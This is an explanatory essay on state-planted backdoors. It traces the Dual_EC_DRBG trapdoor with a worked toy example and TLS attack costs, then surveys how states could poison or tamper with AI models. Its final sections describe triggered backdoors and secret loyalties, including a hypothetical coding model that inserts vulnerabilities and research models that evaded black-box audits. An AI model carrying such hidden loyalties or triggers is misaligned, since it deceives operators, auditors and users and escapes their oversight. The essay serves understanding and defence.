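# State-planted backdoors in AI models and standards, and the Dual_EC_DRBG precedent

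## What a backdoor is, and how standards and AI models reach their users

A backdoor is a deliberately hidden feature of a technical system that gives whoever knows of it access or influence that other users do not have. Most documented backdoors are simple, such as a secret password in a home router. But a state can gain a way into many products at once by hiding a weakness in a component they all share, such as an encryption standard.

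The best-known case involves the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. In September 2013 the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian*, using documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that the agency had been "deliberately weakening international encryption standards". Suspicion soon fell on Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian US agency, had approved. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) traces how the generator won approval and how the disclosure affected NIST.

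AI models are becoming shared components of the same kind. According to a figure cited in *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), 64 percent of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. The paper argues that such use gives foreign states a growing incentive to tamper with the models.

### The definition and its borderline cases

The definition has three conditions: somebody put the feature there on purpose, its users do not know about it, and it is useful to someone who does. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, study software and define a backdoor in nearly the same way, as an intentional construct that is known to the system's implementer, is unknown to its end-user, and compromises the security the user believes the system has. They divide it into an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state. One of their examples is a D-Link router whose settings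 page, reached over a network (the input source), required a password. If the visitor's browser identified itself by one particular string of characters (the trigger), the router skipped the password check (the payload) and gave the visitor the rights of a legitimate user (the privileged state).

This account fits a manufacturer that hides something in its own product better than it fits a state. A company that builds a corrupted standard into its software is the implementer, but it doesn't know about the corruption. A hidden weakness also doesn't always need a trigger. A predictable random-number generator works the same way for everyone, and the planter's only advantage is being able to predict its output. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, handles the unwitting manufacturer better. He asks whether a mechanism subverts the purposes disclosed to the computer's owner, whether it runs without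 the owner's consent, and whether an undisclosed actor controls it. Only the last question concerns the planter, who can be anyone. The wider term "implant" covers any hidden change planted in a model, dataset or standard for a state's benefit, with or without a trigger.

A backdoor is intentional, so an ordinary programming error does not count as one. A programmer who forgets to limit the length of an input, for example, may accidentally leave an opening for an attacker. Zdziarski excludes such errors because including them would make every vulnerability a backdoor. He also excludes sound mechanisms that attackers have broken into, which he calls compromised.

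If an intelligence agency finds the error and tells no one, the error is still not a backdoor, because nobody planted it. The agency can use it to read people's messages, and those people are no better off than they would be with a backdoor. The agency may be wrong to withhold a warning, but it has not corrupted the product or deceived the people who made it.

If the agency had arranged for the same error to enter the code, all three conditions would hold, but the code might look no different. Thomas and Francillon call this a deniable backdoor and concede that it cannot be told apart from an accident on technical evidence alone. Signs of intent have to come from elsewhere, such as the logs in which software projects record who changed what. As an example, Thomas and Francillon cite a failed attempt to backdoor the Linux operating system in 2003. The eleven real backdoors in their main comparison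 were all more blatant, like the D-Link string, and their makers could not claim they were accidents.

### The Clipper chip

An access scheme that its makers announce does not meet the condition of being hidden. The standard example is the Clipper chip, a device for scrambling telephone calls. On 16 April 1993, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) publicly explained that each device would have a key in two parts, held in separate databases by two independent bodies. Officials with legal authorisation for a wiretap, normally a court order, would present it to both bodies, collect the parts and decode the call. Specialists call this arrangement key escrow.

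Anyone who bought a Clipper telephone could know that the government had a way in, so Clipper was not a backdoor by the definition used here. Public debate uses the word more loosely. Zdziarski notes that both sides spoke of backdoors in 2016, when the FBI sought a court order to make Apple help it get past the security of Apple's own software.

Clipper's encryption algorithm, Skipjack, which NSA had designed, did stay secret. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) gives the official reason, which was that anyone who knew the algorithm could have built devices that used it without depositing keys. But secrecy also kept the public from checking for an unannounced backdoor. NIST received 320 comments on the proposal, two of them in favour, according to Kostyuk and Landau. Fifteen industry organisations and 193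 individuals objected to the secret algorithm, and one individual alleged that it contained a back door in addition to the escrowed keys. NIST replied that the algorithm had "no trap doors or any known weaknesses" and that independent experts had examined it. The public could not verify this until the government declassified Skipjack in 1998.

NIST approved the scheme in February 1994 for voluntary use. That year the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could encrypt a call with the chip while keeping the keys out of the government's reach. The system never caught on in the private sector, according to Route Fifty's *NIST retires security standards* (2015). People who knew about the access could decline the product, but they can't make that choice when a weakness is hidden from them.

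### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

Cryptographers publish their algorithms so that others can look for faults. The secrecy of a message therefore depends on the key, a number that the algorithm uses to scramble and unscramble it. In a strong system, an eavesdropper has no better method than trying every key, and each bit added to the key's length doubles the number of possible keys. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US government standard of the 1970s, used 56-bit keys, which allow 2^56 possibilities, or about 72 quadrillion. In 1997 a project that linked thousands of computers found a DES key in 96 days. A year later a purpose-built machine costing $250,000 took 56 hours. DES's successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), uses keys of at least 128 bits.

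The calculation assumes that every key is equally likely. If an eavesdropper knows enough about how a device picks its keys to narrow the candidates to a million, an ordinary computer can try them all, however long the keys are.

Physical processes supply genuine randomness, but too slowly for the number of keys that modern communication uses. Devices therefore rely on a pseudo-random-number generator, a function that stretches a short random sequence, called the seed, into a much longer one. Cryptographers require that no efficient test can tell the output from truly random bits, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. A generator with a hidden weakness makes an attractive backdoor because whoever can predict its output can calculate the encryption keys, even if the encryption algorithm is flawless.

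### How a standard passes into products

A technical standard is a published document that specifies exactly what an algorithm does and the format of its input and output, so that products from different makers work together. In cryptography, it is also a mark of quality. Kostyuk and Landau write that an algorithm without a standard is "a mathematical curiosity", not something to build into products, and they credit public vetting before adoption for how rarely approved algorithms are broken.

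The amount of vetting varies between standards bodies. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) charges membership fees high enough that few universities belong. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) admits only national standards bodies, so academic cryptographers are largely excluded. At NIST, academic cryptographers play a large part in evaluating proposals. NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and is not a regulator. Its job is to promote American industry through measurement and standards, and industry has regarded it as impartial between companies and between countries.

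NIST's influence comes from government purchasing. It issues Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) for federal agencies outside national security. Once NIST had approved DES as a FIPS, manufacturers put it into the equipment they sold to those agencies, and it then spread to equipment used by private industry and sometimes foreign governments. Without the new standard described in the Clipper notice, an agency that preferred escrowed encryption would have had to formally waive the DES requirement; the standard let it write key escrow into its purchasing documents. No law obliges a foreign bank to follow these standards, but messages between countries need encryption that both ends support, and governments and companies that distrust one another have ended up relying on the same standards.

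### NSA's two missions

NSA describes its work as signals intelligence, which means intercepting foreign communications, and cybersecurity, which includes protecting the US government's own. An agency that breaks codes knows a lot about making them, so a standards body has reason to want its advice, but the agency may also gain if other people's codes are weak.

The conflict goes back to DES. NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, had no cryptographer on its staff when it asked for proposals in 1973, and NSA evaluated them. NSA hid its influence, but an internal agency history later confirmed that its pressure had produced a 56-bit key where IBM, the designer, wanted 64 bits. That made the search for a key 256 times shorter. The 56-bit key was not a backdoor, because everybody could see its length and anyone with enough computing power could exploit the weakness.

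Congress tried to settle the two agencies' roles in the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made NIST responsible for federal computer standards, with "technical advice and assistance" from NSA. A 1989 agreement between the agencies gave NSA a larger role. It set up a working group with three members from each agency, whose disputes could go to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce. Kostyuk and Landau argue that Defense was very likely to win such disputes. NSA's members overrode NIST's on Clipper and on a standard for digital signatures, and the public knew little about these conflicts.

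The record is mixed. NIST chose AES through an open international competition that began in 1997. It received fifteen full submissions, only one of them written entirely by Americans. Outside researchers published attacks on the candidates, and two Belgians designed the winner. NSA submitted nothing, and it later approved AES for classified data in implementations it had certified.

Whether one agency should hold both missions remains in dispute. In December 2013, after the Snowden disclosures, a presidential review group recommended moving NSA's protective directorate into a separate agency, according to a White House (2013) summary. Fortune (2016) reported that NSA instead planned to unite the protective and spying directorates. In *Good Defense is Good Offense*, Hennessey (2016) defended the merger and dismissed the idea of a tension between the missions as a tired and inaccurate trope.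 The history of the working group is evidence against her view, at least for the early 1990s. The 1989 agreement named NSA's deputy director for information security as the group's contact, and NSA had filled that post with someone from signals intelligence.

### How a language model is made, and where a state could intervene

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a text and calculates what is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are usually billions of adjustable numbers that start at random values. In pre-training, the longest stage, the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. At each step, a program compares the model's prediction with the word fragment that follows and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The resulting model can continue any text but is a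 poor assistant. The developer then makes it usable through post-training on a far smaller and more carefully chosen set of example answers, judgements of which answer is better, and tasks whose results a program can check.

The developer then sells access to the model, publishes its weights, or does both. To sell access, it can keep the weights on its own servers, so customers see only the answers. If it publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download, run and modify it. An open-weight model is still less open than open-source software, because developers seldom publish all the training data.

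Even a person who has the weights cannot read the model's behaviour from them. The D-Link backdoor was a comparison in the router's program, where an analyst could find it, but a model has no such line of code. Banerjee and Aarne stress that a model learns its behaviour from patterns in data. Any response it has learned to a certain phrase is spread across a great many numbers that also serve other purposes, so poisoned data may leave "no obvious fingerprints" in the finished system. Some methods search the weights for malicious patterns, but Banerjee and Aarne count them among the defences that remain badly underdeveloped.

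A state could intervene at several points along this route. It could plant material on the open web, where developers gather training data, or in the curated datasets they use for post-training. This is called data poisoning, and Banerjee and Aarne rank it as the main danger. A state could also recruit or place a member of staff with access to the data, the training code or the weights. It could tamper with the random numbers that set the initial weights and the order of the data, which would influence the model without changing any documents. After training, an intruder could alter the weights file. During distribution, a doctored copy of an open-weight model can circulate under a trusted name, and the operator of a service can change the model behind it without customers noticing.

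A state could also corrupt a standard, such as a test or a reference dataset that many developers adopt. A corrupted standard could reach developers who share no data, staff or code, whereas tampering with one company's weights affects that model and whatever others build from it.

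## The Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor: how it worked, how it was adopted and how it was exposed

NSA designed Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator), which reached users through standards from ISO, NIST and ANSI that adopted it between 2005 and 2007. The generator uses two public constants, P and Q, and whoever chose them could have kept a third number, d, that makes the output predictable. The mathematics proves that NSA had this opportunity, but whether the agency used it has to be judged from documents and testimony.

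### The mechanism in small numbers

A pseudo-random-number generator keeps a secret number, called its state. Whenever a program requests random bits, the generator calculates two numbers from the state, returns one as output and stores the other as the new state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output, so it must be practically impossible to calculate the state from an output.

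A toy version shows how the person who picks the constants can get around this. It uses arithmetic modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The public constants are Q = 5 and P = 17. From state s, the toy outputs Q^s and moves to state P^s. If the state is 3, the output is 10, the remainder of 5^3 = 125, and the new state is 14, the remainder of 17^3 = 4,913.

An eavesdropper who sees the 10 wants to find the 14. One way is to find the exponent s for which 5^s leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 23, a problem called the discrete logarithm. Here there are only 22 exponents to try. With numbers as large as those in real cryptography, raising a number to a power is still quick, but nobody knows a feasible way to reverse it.

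The designer doesn't need to reverse anything, because they created 17 from a secret number, d = 7, by setting P = 5^7, which leaves 17. On seeing the output 10, the designer calculates 10^7, which leaves 14, the new state. This works because the exponents can be applied in either order: 10^7 = (5^3)^7 = (5^7)^3 = 17^3. The designer never learns that the old state was 3, but can now calculate the next output, 5^14 = 13, before the generator produces it, and every later output in the same way.

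According to an archived Wikipedia article, *Dual EC DRBG*, Adam Young and Moti Yung published a method for building this type of backdoor in 1997. The idea was therefore public before NSA proposed its generator.

### The generator itself

Dual_EC_DRBG uses points on an elliptic curve instead of powers. Project Bullrun's *Description of Dual EC*, part of a research website about the generator, describes the curve as the set of pairs (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + ax + b, with all arithmetic modulo a prime number. A fixed rule adds any two points on the curve to give another point on it. Adding together s copies of the point P gives sP, which replaces P^s from the toy example.

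The standards define the generator for three curves. On the smallest, NIST P-256, the state s is a 32-byte number. The generator computes the point sQ, takes its x-coordinate, drops the first two bytes and outputs the other 30. Its next state is the x-coordinate of sP. If P = dQ, anyone who knows d and the point sQ can compute d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP and so find the next state.

The two missing bytes are only a small obstacle, because the attacker can try all 2^16, or 65,536, ways of completing the x-coordinate. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014) describes the steps. About half of the possible x-coordinates match no point on the curve. Each of the others belongs to two points, (x, y) and (x, −y), but both lead to the same next state, so the attacker keeps one. That leaves about 2^15, or 32,768, candidates. The attacker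 multiplies each by d, calculates the generator's next output, and compares it with the actual output. Two more bytes of output are normally enough to identify the right candidate.

### What it cost to break a web connection

The attacker needs to see some of the generator's output, which TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, can reveal. Each TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the browser and the server send each other random values unencrypted. The server may then take a secret number from the same generator, and the two sides derive their encryption keys from that number. An eavesdropper who knows d can use the public values to recover the generator's state and calculate the secret number.

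Checkoway and colleagues tested this on four widely available software libraries. They did not know the d for the standard P and Q, so they substituted their own constants, much as an intruder had replaced Q in Juniper Networks firewalls. They then attacked the altered libraries on a cluster of 16 processors. The table gives the longest time each attack could take. It includes one intermediate OpenSSL case from *Dual EC* (2015), a history of the generator by Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, three members of the same team.

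| Library and circumstances | What the attacker had to guess | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | 16 bits | 0.04 minutes |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | 32 bits | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, several connections observed | 32 bits | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, one connection observed | about 34 bits | 183 minutes |
| OpenSSL (repaired), extra input known | 16 bits | 0.02 minutes |
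| OpenSSL (repaired), exact time unknown | 16 bits and the microsecond | 83 minutes |
| OpenSSL (repaired), k further bits unknown | the same and k bits | 83 × 2^k minutes |

Small programming choices account for the differences. A TLS server normally reveals 28 random bytes in its main random value, two fewer than a full block of output. The attacker must guess four bytes of the coordinate instead of two, which raises the number of candidates from about 2^15 to about 2^31. The C version of BSAFE kept unused bytes for the next request, so its session identifier and main random value came from one continuous stream, and the attacker could piece together a full block. OpenSSL mixed the time, a counter and a process number into each request, so the attacker had to guess those as well.

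OpenSSL's version also had a bug that stopped the library from running when the generator was switched on, even though the library had passed official certification. Few people are likely to have used that version, and the researchers had to fix the bug before they could attack it. SChannel's version worked, but SChannel used the generator only if someone enabled it. Only the two BSAFE libraries used the generator by default.

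The computing power required would not have deterred an intelligence agency from attacking systems that used the generator. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 processors could finish most of these attacks within a minute. The attacker can also record a connection and break it years later. If the server signs its messages with DSA or ECDSA, two common methods, the attacker can compute its long-term signing key from a single recovered number and then impersonate the server.

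In a May 2014 talk, Richard George, technical director of NSA's protective branch until 2011, doubted these claims. He said he had challenged critics to generate their own parameters and demonstrate the attack, and that no one had done it. Checkoway and colleagues had posted results of such a demonstration a month earlier.

### From a banking committee to three standards

X9F1, a committee that writes banking standards under ANSI's rules, was the first to consider the generator. Work on the committee's random-number standard, X9.82, began around 1998. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who joined the work in 2003, recalls in his December 2013 slides, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, that it made little progress at first and eventually became mainly a US government effort. He writes that most of the people doing it came from NIST and NSA, with some help from Canada's signals intelligence agency.

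Meanwhile, ISO was writing its own random-number standard, and its draft did not include Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and sent a 153-page replacement based on X9.82, which included Dual_EC_DRBG and the P and Q that NIST later published. ISO based its standard on the American text and issued it as ISO 18031 in 2005.

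Kostyuk and Landau regard this order of events as a clever move by NSA, because it delayed scrutiny by academic cryptographers. However, NIST got ANSI's permission to post the June 2004 draft of X9.82, which described the generator in full, before a public workshop that July. NIST took the draft down afterwards.

NSA employees attended the workshop, but Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented the generator. Its obvious drawback was speed. Checkoway and colleagues put it at two orders of magnitude slower than the alternatives even with every known optimisation, and others have estimated that it was thousands of times slower. Johnson's slides justified the slowness by claiming "increased assurance", on the grounds that the generator's security rested on the well-studied discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves, on which other parts of a security system might already depend.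 This argument holds only against attackers who do not know d.

RSA Security, which sold BSAFE, also belonged to the ANSI committee. It later said it had made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in BSAFE in 2004, two years before NIST approved the generator.

### "Do you know where Q comes from?"

Kelsey emailed this question to Johnson on 27 October 2004. Johnson answered that P was the curve's ordinary base point, which is a public constant, and that Q was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". NIST released the exchange ten years later, and Bernstein and colleagues reproduce it.

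A private key here means a number e for which Q = eP, and anyone who has e can quickly calculate d. In the toy version e is 19, since 17^19 leaves a remainder of 5. If Johnson was right, whoever made Q had the key to the backdoor at that moment and could either keep it or destroy it.

Johnson also mentioned that the designers could have avoided the problem by producing Q with a public procedure, as they would another standard base point. For example, they could have published an arbitrary string of characters, scrambled it with a standard function and used the result as Q's x-coordinate. Anyone could then have repeated the calculation, and nobody would have known d. Cryptographers call a constant made this way a nothing-up-my-sleeve number. But Johnson wrote that "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it". Kelsey said in 2014 that he hadn't understood at the time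 why this mattered.

By January 2005 Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian cryptography company, had worked out the backdoor, and the company filed a provisional patent application. It covered using the generator to give law enforcement access to keys, as well as choosing the points so that nobody had such access. It also described how the opening messages of TLS would supply the output an eavesdropper needs.

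The US patent office sends applications that might affect national security to defence agencies, and in spring 2005 it referred this one to the Department of Defense, which includes NSA. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that NSA knew of the backdoor by April 2005 at the latest. The referral shows that the department had the application, but not who in NSA read it. In April 2007, NSA itself recommended against keeping a later version of the application secret.

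Certicom did not advertise the discovery. In an email after the 2013 disclosures, Brown wrote that he had tried to make the possibility public "at first quietly", through the patent and a remark in a research paper of March 2006. He had expected wider publicity to make the committee and NIST withdraw the default points. The full application appeared online in July 2006 but went generally unnoticed until December 2013. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *A few more notes on NSA random number* (2013), points out that at least some members of the ANSI committee had reason to suspect a backdoor. He wonders whether anyone asked where the default constants came from, and Kelsey's email shows that one person did.

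### Why NIST kept the constants

Niels Ferguson, a cryptographer at Microsoft, reported the attack to the ANSI committee in 2005. According to Kelsey, NSA replied that it had generated P and Q "in a secure, classified way". NSA also said that it wanted existing devices that used these points to qualify for federal certification, and that other users could reasonably generate their own points.

The committee discussed the matter and concluded that it "didn't seem like a real threat", according to Kelsey's slides. He writes that the obvious fix would have been to replace P and Q with verifiably random points. But at least one vendor had already built a product with the original points, so the committee instead added a procedure for implementers to generate their own.

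Hardly anyone had a reason to generate their own points for Dual_EC_DRBG. Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* (2014) quotes the text NIST published, which advised readers to use the standard points "to avoid using potentially weak points". The text also required those points in any product seeking certification under FIPS 140-2, the federal standard for cryptographic equipment. A company that protected itself from the backdoor by generating its own points would therefore have lost the certificate it needed to sell to federal agencies. As far as NIST knows, nobody ever generated their own points.

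NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG as one of four approved generators in Special Publication 800-90, part of a series of recommendations. Kostyuk and Landau call it a FIPS. The link to certification explains the confusion, because the pressure to use the standard constants came through FIPS 140-2.

NIST's staff were poorly placed to challenge NSA on the mathematics. In an internal draft about choosing a generator, Kelsey noted in the section on Dual_EC_DRBG that he had reached the limit of his competence, and asked for help from Johnson, a colleague or "one of the NSA guys". Further down he added: "I'm really blowing smoke here." Kelsey's *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015) lists NIST's reliance on NSA's expertise among the causes of the failure, along with an editing committee that ignored or minimised outside criticism and included a champion of the generator. Outside reviewers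 whom NIST's advisers consulted in 2014 also blamed a lack of in-house expertise and too much trust in NSA, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014).

NIST also asked the wrong question. Citing Kelsey's own review, Kostyuk and Landau note that NIST asked whether someone had corrupted the algorithm, and found no evidence of it, but did not ask whether someone could have. A Q with a known d looks exactly like a Q without one, so examining the constants could not have revealed corruption. A few lines of algebra were enough to show that corruption was possible, and that would have justified replacing Q without accusing anyone.

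### Warnings from outside, 2006 and 2007

NIST published its draft in December 2005 and asked for comments by 1 February 2006. In March, Kristian Gjøsteen of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology sent NIST a paper showing that the output was biased, with some bit patterns appearing slightly too often. He thought the practical effect was modest but the flaw was unacceptable in a generator whose selling point was its mathematical foundation. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko of Eindhoven University of Technology improved his attack and called the generator insecure.

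The bias and the backdoor both exist because the generator drops only 16 bits of each x-coordinate, and the remaining bits carry too much information about the point they came from. Dropping many more bits would have reduced the bias and closed the backdoor. If the generator had dropped half of each coordinate, somebody who knew d would have had to try 2^128 completions instead of 2^16. The researchers who complained about the bias did not mention a backdoor, but the bias alone gave NIST a reason to drop more bits, even if nobody suspected NSA.

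NIST published the standard in June 2006 without correcting the bias. Its later compilation of public comments includes neither paper. Both papers came after the deadline, but Bernstein and colleagues found that NIST had acted on other late comments and was still editing the text in May.

The public warning about a backdoor came in a short informal talk at the Crypto conference in August 2007. Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow showed that whoever had generated P and Q could predict the output, but they explicitly did not accuse NIST of planting a backdoor. Three months later, the security writer Bruce Schneier brought the result to a wider public in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, where he told readers not to use the generator under any circumstances. He also noted that outsiders could not tell whether NSA, a single employee or no one had the secret numbers.

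Schneier could not see why NSA had wanted the generator in the standard. He thought it made no sense as a trapdoor, because it was public and rather obvious, or as engineering, because it was too slow for anyone to choose willingly. He naturally assumed that engineers would avoid a slow generator with a known problem. But many buyers of security software use whatever generator the library's maker has set as the default, and RSA had already made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in its own library.

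NIST replied to Schneier in a letter that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have, the 'secret numbers'", so it left the generator in place. Academic cryptographers considered Dual_EC_DRBG discredited, and until 2013 few of them seem to have checked whether products still contained it.

### Two changes that helped an attacker

The text of the standard changed between its publication and Shumow and Ferguson's talk. The 2006 version hindered anyone holding d, because it let a program mix additional input, such as the current time, into the state at the start of each request. An attacker who recovered the point sQ from the last block of one request could calculate sP. But the generator made its next state from the old s combined with the input, and the attacker did not know s. Even an attacker who knew the input could not calculate the next state unless a single request had produced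 more than one block.

In March 2007 NIST issued a revision that added a step at the end of each request. This step replaced the state s with the x-coordinate of sP, which the attacker can calculate, before the generator mixed in any new input. The attacker then only had to guess that input. The official purpose of the step was to stop someone who steals the current state from working out earlier output. Bernstein and colleagues object that a simpler and faster change would have given the same protection without helping the attacker.

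It is hard to tell from the text whether anyone intended this. Committees often choose clumsy solutions, and none of the attacks in the table depended on the revision. Microsoft's programmers made a mistake that left SChannel behaving like the 2006 version, but SChannel was still open to attack because it used no additional input.

NSA's part in the other change is documented. In April 2008, Eric Rescorla, an independent engineer, and Margaret Salter of NSA proposed an addition to TLS called Extended Random. Their document acknowledges Department of Defense funding. The addition let each side of a connection send a much longer random value. An attacker would then see at least a full block of output, which cuts the work on the P-256 curve from about 2^31 candidates to about 2^15. On the two larger curves, a long enough value makes an otherwise infeasible attack feasible.

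The stated reason for Extended Random was that the public random values should be at least twice as long as the security level, for "cryptographic parity". The proposal did not define the phrase, and Bernstein and colleagues found no attack that the existing 28 bytes would fail to stop. The engineers who maintain TLS never adopted it or three similar proposals made between 2006 and 2010. BSAFE nevertheless contained the code for Extended Random, switched off in the version that Checkoway and colleagues studied. *The strange story of "Extended Random"* reports that Green and his colleagues knew of no other product that implemented it. In measurements of TLS traffic published in 2012, clients requested it in about one of every 77,000 connections, so at least some users had switched it on.

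### The disclosures of 2013

Press reports of 5 September 2013, based on Snowden's documents, described a secret NSA effort against encryption, including a programme codenamed Bullrun. The effort also included the SIGINT Enabling Project, which cost about $250 million a year. A budget document described the project as engaging with US and foreign technology companies to "covertly influence and/or overtly leverage their commercial products' designs". One of its aims was to "influence policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies". The named targets included TLS, encrypted chat and internet telephony.

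These passages do not name Dual_EC_DRBG, and neither did the first *New York Times* article. It described a standard that NIST adopted in 2006 and a weakness that two Microsoft cryptographers discovered in 2007, which fits no other known case. The *Times* wrote that classified memos "appear to confirm" that NSA had engineered the weakness. It also reported that the agency had written the standard, pushed it on the international group and privately called the effort "a challenge in finesse". Five days later the *Times* named the generator, and NIST reopened the standard for comment and soon advised against using the generator.

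Later that month, Green wrote in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) that the leak pointed very emphatically at an unnamed "2006 NIST standard". The budget document is therefore direct evidence of a general policy of weakening standards, but the link to Dual_EC_DRBG depends on the *Times*'s description of the memos.

Cryptographers had long suspected the generator, but they were surprised by how widely companies had adopted it. NIST's validation list showed it in dozens of commercial software libraries, and Project Bullrun's *Exploitability in TLS* counts hundreds of certified implementations. Most offered it only as an option. BSAFE mattered more because it used the generator by default and because other companies built products on BSAFE, as Threatpost noted.

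In December 2013 Reuters reported that NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the preferred, or default, generator in BSAFE. Reuters relied on two unnamed people familiar with the contract, which it did not publish. RSA denied that it had entered into any contract with the intention of weakening its products, and declined to discuss its dealings with customers. The denial did not address whether RSA had taken the money. RSA could have accepted payment for what it believed to be a sound algorithm, since few people outside NSA could have known about the backdoor in 2004.

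RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, gave a different explanation in February 2014. He said the market for RSA's encryption tools had increasingly narrowed to the federal government and its suppliers, and that making Dual_EC_DRBG the default allowed the company to meet certification requirements. This explanation is weak because SP 800-90 approved three faster generators that would also have met the requirements, and RSA had made its choice before SP 800-90 existed.

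### The evidence of intent and NSA's answers

Whoever generated Q could have kept d, and NIST has confirmed that the points came from NSA. Checkoway and colleagues proved that a holder of d could break real TLS connections. Nobody has published d for the standard constants, so no outsider can demonstrate that NSA has it. Project Bullrun's *Vulnerability of the RNG ecosystem* therefore does not decide whether the designers actually created a backdoor, but Kostyuk and Landau treat NSA's backdoor as established.

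The evidence for their view is strong even without the leaked memos. Johnson wrote the email before any public controversy, while presenting the generator on the committee's behalf. It indicates that NSA had a private key for Q when the points were made and suppressed discussion of the alternative that would have removed all suspicion. An honest designer would have lost nothing by adopting that alternative before products used the points. The memos, the reported payment and the proposal for Extended Random all fit this explanation, but none of them proves it alone, and the report of the payment relies on unnamed sources.

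Former NSA officials have offered a more innocent account. George said in his 2014 talk that the agency wanted the generator in the standard only for its own use, and that he had assumed nobody else would use it because it was ugly and slow. He also said he had told the standard's authors that others could use any parameters they liked, which agrees with what Kelsey remembers of NSA's reply in 2005. But the June 2004 draft already tied certification to NSA's points, and that rule stayed when the procedure for generating one's own points was added. If the Reuters report is right, NSA also paid to make the generator the default in a leading commercial library, even though it supposedly expected no one else to use it.

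Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA director of research, came closest to an admission. In the February 2015 issue of the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, he called it regrettable that NSA had kept supporting the generator after researchers pointed out the possible trapdoor. He did not say whether the trapdoor was real. The French newspaper *Le Monde* reported the article as an admission that NSA had planted a backdoor, according to *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II*. The same post says that NSA distanced itself from the article, with a spokesperson saying that Wertheimer had submitted it after retiring in autumn 2014.

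Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, wrote in *The NSA, NIST and the AMS* (2015) that either NSA had chosen P and Q honestly and for some reason would not say so, or it had planted a backdoor and its representatives were misleading mathematicians about it. He was also one of the thirty people who signed a reply in the Notices of the AMS (2015). They pointed out that Wertheimer "never issues a direct denial", and asked NSA either to address the question of the backdoor or to explain why it would not.

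A denial by NSA would not be convincing without proof. The agency could provide that proof by publishing a seed and a procedure from which anyone could recalculate Q, but Johnson's email suggests that no such seed exists.

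## What can be hidden in an AI model, and by which route

Whoever chose the constants of Dual_EC_DRBG could hide only the ability to predict the generator's output. Tampering with an AI model can change almost anything the model does. Banerjee and Aarne divide the possibilities into sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker's purposes. How much an attacker can achieve depends on where in the model's development they can intervene.

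### Hidden behaviours, from crude to subtle

The crudest implant degrades a model's performance. A state might use one to make a rival's model reason badly or waste computing power. Banerjee and Aarne expect developers to notice the loss in routine capability tests. They also doubt that states will invest much in such sabotage until AI becomes central to weapons development, as nuclear technology was when the Stuxnet malware attacked it.

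A systematic political bias, such as favouring the Chinese Communist Party in every conversation that touches on politics, is harder to see in any single answer. Evaluators can find it by asking many questions on sensitive subjects, so Banerjee and Aarne rank it as the least worrying form of subversion. Proving that somebody planted the bias is harder, because a model may pick up the opinions of a censored press simply because its training data contain a lot of it. People also disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

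A model with a triggered backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary tests miss the backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger. In one hypothetical case from Banerjee and Aarne, a coding model recognises from context that it is working on US government software and adds subtle vulnerabilities. In another, an autonomous drone fails to engage any target that displays a certain visual marker.

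The subtlest kind of hidden behavior is a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users. Such a model might omit evidence damaging to the principal when it drafts a briefing for officials, and help the principal in a quite different way when it writes code.

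Forethought's summary of *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes two scales for comparing these behaviours. Activation breadth ranges from responding only to a narrow trigger defined by the attacker to continuously assessing whether to act. Action breadth ranges from taking a single action fixed in advance to choosing whatever actions appear to serve the principal. A typical triggered backdoor is narrow on both scales, with one input and one response, while a full secret loyalty is broad on both. A model could also be narrow on one scale and broad on the other, for example by waiting for a password and then choosing its own actions, or by constantly checking for chances to insert one particular flaw.

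Researchers have built biased models and triggered backdoors many times. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first narrow secret loyalties, in small open-weight models that encouraged users with extreme views to act on them when doing so would benefit one politician. A loyalty that is broad on both scales is still hypothetical. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, but might acquire them soon. They also think a sophisticated loyalty differs from a basic backdoor mainly in the model's abilities, so the same poisoned data could be more dangerous in a more capable model, though nobody has demonstrated this.

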